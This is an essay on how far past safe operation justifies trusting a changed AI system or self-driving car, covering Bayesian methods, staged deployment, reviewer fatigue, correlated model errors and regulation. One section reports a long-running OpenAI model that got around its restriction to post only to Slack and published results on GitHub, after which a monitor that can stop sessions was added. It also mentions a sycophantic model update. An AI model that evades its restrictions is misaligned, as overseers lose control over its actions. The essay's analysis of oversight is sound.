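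Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to give partial credit for old evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. The conservative version uses a few beliefs that an assessor can defend and derives the least favorable conclusion consistent with them.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident for each season that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000. After the car completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that it fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000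 winter scenarios without a failure raises this confidence to 89.9%.

The 1,000 winter scenarios provided about as much evidence as 120 summer scenarios would have. More winter driving would add little, because the remaining doubt is whether winter is a fair guide to summer. The car itself stays the same in this analysis, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave cases where the software and the conditions both change to future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends the general method to new versions of a vehicle, but an assessor still has to state how confident they are that the new version is no worse. For GPT-4o's update, 90% confidence would have seemed modest after it passed its tests and an A/B trial.

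### Starting small

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) argue that a company needs enough confidence in the next few months of operating a small fleet of cars, not proof on the first day that its cars will be safe for thirty years. If those months pass without an accident, the company has better evidence for the next few. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies similar reasoning to new airliners. About a thousand test flights can't support a claim about hundreds of millions of future flights, but together with evidence from development, they may support one about a small fleet's first six months.

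Bishop and colleagues calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the chance of an accident exceeds a level the company or regulator has accepted. Safe driving extends the horizon, but a growing fleet reaches it sooner. A horizon of a million miles lasts ten weeks at 100,000 miles a week and five weeks at 200,000, so the method also limits how fast the company should add cars.

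Expanding use in stages can be slow. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for someone with no prior opinion, a stage has a 90% chance of no failure only if it is at most a ninth as long as all the failure-free operation before it. After 9,000 failure-free hours, the next stage could last 1,000 hours, and the one after it about 1,100. Seven stages would roughly double the total, but even with a 90% chance at each stage, the chance of getting through all seven without a failure is only 0.9⁷, or 48%.

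Strong evidence from before the launch allows faster growth. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that reduces the 275 million miles needed for deaths to 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. That confidence is hard to justify for a car that relies on machine learning, because established ways of checking conventional software against its requirements don't work well on such systems.

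The horizon calculation also assumes that the chance of an accident stays the same from one trip to the next. A company that retrains its model partway to the horizon would therefore have to justify how much of the old record applies to the new release, or shrink its operation for a while and build up accident-free use again.

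## Deployment plans that assume reliability will grow

A company that adds cars only as fast as its accident-free record allows also delays any reduction in deaths the cars would bring. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated how many more people would die because of such a delay. Their study is probably the strongest argument for deploying a machine while it is still mediocre and letting it improve in use.

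### Lives lost while waiting

Kalra and Groves compared allowing sales of self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios, varying factors such as how fast people buy the cars and how fast the cars improve. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

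RAND projected that waiting to deploy self-driving cars would never save more lives in the long run, partly because it expects the cars to improve faster the more they drive. Kalra told the Arizona radio station KJZZ (2017) that a "huge amount" of the savings came from reaching the 90% level years earlier.

But the researchers put that learning into the model themselves. Kalra and Groves (2017) say in the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, that it does not predict how fast safety will change, because the user supplies that figure. The study therefore estimates how much learning would help, but does not establish whether driving produces it.

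A simpler calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year if they did all the driving, and self-driving cars do half of it as soon as they go on sale. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would then save 2,000 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 18,000. The last column shows the result if the first cars are 10% more dangerous than human drivers.

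| Plan | Lives saved in 20 years | If the first cars are 10% more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, and the cars never improve | 40,000 | −40,000 |
| Wait ten years, then deploy cars that are 90% safer | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Deploy now, and work off the road makes the cars 90% safer in ten years | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| Deploy now, and driving makes the cars 90% safer in five years | 280,000 | 260,000 |

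If the cars start out safer than people, slow learning cuts the advantage of early deployment from 100,000 lives to 20,000 but doesn't reverse it. Early deployment does worse than waiting only if the cars never improve, and a company would have little reason to withhold better software from cars already on the road. If the cars start out less safe than people, early deployment is justified only if using them speeds up their improvement.

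Kalra has compared self-driving cars to new human drivers, whom "we allow" on the road "with a fairly low threshold of performance" (quoted in Said 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*). But teenagers are more dangerous than the average driver, while RAND's policy requires cars to be safer than average on the first day. A firm therefore can't rely on RAND's result if it deploys an agent that is worse than its staff and expects it to catch up.

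Waymo's record suggests that cars can improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Its cars already seemed far safer than human drivers after 57 million miles, less than 0.002% of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year.

That weakens the case for selling mediocre cars to gather miles, but it makes delaying good ones look worse. Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that about 108 people died on American roads each day in 2024. They cite airbags as a precedent. By one estimate, airbags caused 320 deaths up to January 2009, and engineers changed the design to reduce the danger. US officials estimate that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives from 1975 to 2017, so waiting for a perfect airbag would have led to far more deaths than it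 prevented.

The people at risk may not be the ones who benefit, however. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) raises the case of a technology that reduces deaths overall but kills more cyclists, which the public might reasonably reject. Kalra herself said that the right time to deploy is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. (RAND discloses that her husband ran a robotics company developing autonomous vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the work.)

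In her 2017 slides *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles Amid Uncertainty*, Kalra suggested a graduated approach that weighs the risk of each expansion against the information it yields. Federal rules at the time allowed exemptions for 2,500 unconventional vehicles a year, and a bill proposed raising that number to 100,000. A larger fleet can reveal smaller differences in safety between the cars and human drivers, but it exposes more people to harm if the cars turn out to be worse.

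### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI makes a similar argument for AI in general. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases systems in steps and learns from each one. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says it once expected a sudden jump to very powerful AI. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system".

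OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When a few staff used it, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. In one case, it was instructed to post results only to Slack, but it got around its restrictions and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

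The example supports OpenAI's claim that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. But it also shows a weakness in the policy, because learning from the current system helps only to the extent that the next one fails in similar ways. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, so years of experience with them had not prepared OpenAI for a model that kept trying.

The evidence that the fix worked is also limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. But KataGo also resisted the attacks it had trained on, then lost to variants of them. A pause also can't undo what has already happened. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but several people had already used the model's method in their own work.

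OpenAI has since put more weight on evidence gathered before deployment. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported a two-week pause in some training and said the largest planned run would wait for more evidence of alignment. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

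In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published on 2 December, Patel proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model's safeguards enough to release it shouldn't trust the model with the more dangerous job of building the next one. This is a good argument against secret use, but 90 days of public use would mostly reveal errors that users notice in the kinds of work they ask for, and AI research may produce different errors.

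### Whether people keep checking

Most deployment plans have a person check an agent's work until it proves reliable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how that checking changes as users gain experience. Claude Code normally asks permission before each action, but users can approve all actions in advance. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

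Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That would be a sensible way to supervise a trusted colleague, but the study didn't measure how many errors the users caught. About a third of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they gave Claude harder work.

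People were also less involved in the more complex work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of the most complex. Anthropic warns that programming is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the result. Checking an entry in an accounts office may take the same expertise as making it.

A user's trust in an agent grows from session to session, although the agent's weights stay the same until the next release. Some of that trust is probably justified, because the user has learned what the agent does well. But the user may extend that trust to a new release without testing whether it still does the same things well.

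Routine approval also dulls attention, an effect that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users stopped reading them.

Controlled experiments give better evidence. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. Participants caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets in a simulated baggage screening task. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

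Suppose an invoice assistant's error rate drops from 10% to 1%, and its reviewers miss errors at the rates Wolfe found. The number of errors that get past them would fall from 16 per 1,000 invoices to three, or about a fifth, even though the assistant makes only a tenth as many. If the reviewers stopped checking, ten errors would get through, which is still fewer than 16, so relaxing the checks can be reasonable. The risk is that the next release returns to a 10% error rate while nobody is checking, which would let 100 errors through.

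A person who has stopped watching may also take too long to step in. MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021) warns that a driver needs time to understand a situation before taking over. It concludes that cars relying on a human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones.

### Using a second model as the checker

A firm can have a second model check the work, which costs little and avoids the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers, but the second model may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set of 349 models,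 the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

Using a checker from another vendor helps only somewhat. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

Suppose an assistant processes 10,000 invoices and gets 500 wrong. A second model with the same error rate processes the same invoices separately, and the firm reviews every invoice on which the two disagree. An error gets through only if both models make the same error.

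| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's errors | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, invoices the checker also gets wrong | 25 | 250 |
| Same wrong answer, so nobody reviews it | 8 | 150 |
| Disagreements to review | 967 | 600 |

The first column assumes that two wrong answers match a third of the time. The second uses Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% and an invented assumption that the checker also gets wrong half of the questions the assistant gets wrong. The checker is still useful in the second case, because it catches 70% of the errors, but nearly 20 times as many get through as when errors are independent. The models also disagree less often, so a manager who judged the system by how rarely they disagree would prefer the worse pair.

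Kim and colleagues' figures may exaggerate the problem. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, which people would also choose. Researchers have also found errors in the benchmark's answer key, and on those questions two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. Still, when Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepted the errors it shared with them. They recommend measuring each pair of model and judge against known correct answers.

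### One error in every copy

Suppose each of 1,000 firms employs its own bookkeeper, and each bookkeeper independently has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule. About ten firms will get it wrong. If all 1,000 firms instead use the same AI release, with the same 1% chance, the average is still ten. But now there is a 99% chance that no firm gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all of them do. Tax officials can sort out ten wrong returns much more easily than a thousand at once.

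Sharing a release has advantages too. An error that occurs in a thousand offices is more likely to be noticed, and one correction can reach them all. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a 4brad essay on self-driving cars, adds that competing developers can learn from one company's public failure. The first advantage disappears if every firm tells its own clerk about the error and none tells the vendor. Austin's tickets may have had a similar problem, reaching only the people at Waymo who paid them.

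Using different models reduces the problem less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers ranking independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With language models, about 20% got none. An applicant can lose every interview because of a preference that many models share, rather than the one interview usually lost to a human recruiter's odd preference.

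### Rules that treat learning as a controlled change

Regulators have begun to deal with products that change after approval. *Automated Vehicles*, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, asks about a car whose software keeps learning, "At what point do the original test results no longer apply?"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to get permission for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application to request permission for certain future changes.

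In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for three documents: a list of planned changes, a description of how they will gather data and retrain, test and install each update, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. A company whose software flags strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners and promise to release an update only if it finds at least as many strokes as the current version in a separate set of scans. If the update fails that test, the company can't install it under the plan. If the company wants the software to find tumors as well, it has to apply again.

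This kind of plan suits a device with one job and a measurable right answer. A plan for an office agent would be harder to write because the developer can't list every task the agent may affect. A plan also protects only against the harms that its tests measure. OpenAI's tests for the flattering GPT-4o update didn't measure sycophancy, so promising to pass them wouldn't have stopped the update.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 15, developers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that saves wrong entries and later copies them has this kind of problem. Under Article 43, changes do not need a new assessment if the developer planned them in advance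 and documented them in the original assessment.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An ordinary invoice assistant isn't on the high-risk list, so its users will have to set their own conditions.

### When to give an agent more autonomy

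A firm should count errors separately for each type of situation, along with how often that situation arises. Scanlon and colleagues note that federal crash reports for self-driving cars leave out the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. The researchers also describe a self-driving service in San Francisco that began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove mostly where the usual crash rate was more than 30% above average, so its crash count could have risen even if its driving hadn't changed.

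For the invoice assistant, the counts might look like this:

| Type of invoice | Entries audited | Errors found | Cost of an error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular domestic supplier | 3,000 | 0 | $20 | Post without review |
| Foreign supplier, ambiguous date | 150 | 6 | $20 | Review until a fix has held |
| Supplier with new bank details | 40 | 0 | $30,000 | A person approves each payment |

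A run of 3,000 entries without an error rules out an error rate much above 0.1%, while 40 entries without an error are consistent with a rate of 7%. The firm can therefore give the assistant more freedom with regular suppliers without trusting it with changed bank details.

Those counts apply to one release. Before switching to another, the firm should test it on past tasks, including both ones the assistant failed and ones it did well. It should run each task several times, because the Princeton study found that agents often get mixed results on the same task. Developers can do this on a larger scale. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI replays earlier conversations with a new model before release to estimate how often it will misbehave. A customer that can't find out when the vendor changes the model can't know when to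 rerun its tests, so it should keep more of its checks.

A firm needs separate evidence that a fix works. If the vendor corrects the date problem using invoices from six British suppliers, the firm should test the correction on invoices from other suppliers, then count new date errors over a period long enough that several would have appeared before the fix.

To find errors that nobody reports, someone has to audit a random sample of entries, including those that both the assistant and its checker accepted. The firm can also plant errors to measure what share its reviewers catch. If they catch 14 of 20 planted errors and 35 real ones, their catch rate is about 70%, so the ledger probably had about 50 real errors, of which about 15 remain. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Planted errors also give reviewers more to find, which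 may help them stay alert.

Customers can't audit a vendor's training or internal monitoring this way, so they depend on outsiders with access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

Reviewing 3,000 routine invoices at a minute each takes 50 hours. At an error rate of 0.1%, this would prevent at most three errors costing $60 in total, which wouldn't justify the clerks' time. Checking a sample of 100 would take less than two hours and still reveal a serious regression. A minute spent reviewing changed bank details costs very little compared with a $30,000 payment to a forger. The firm could safely give the assistant more freedom with these changes if the bank held the first payment to each new account for a day, because a clerk who found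 an error could still cancel the payment.
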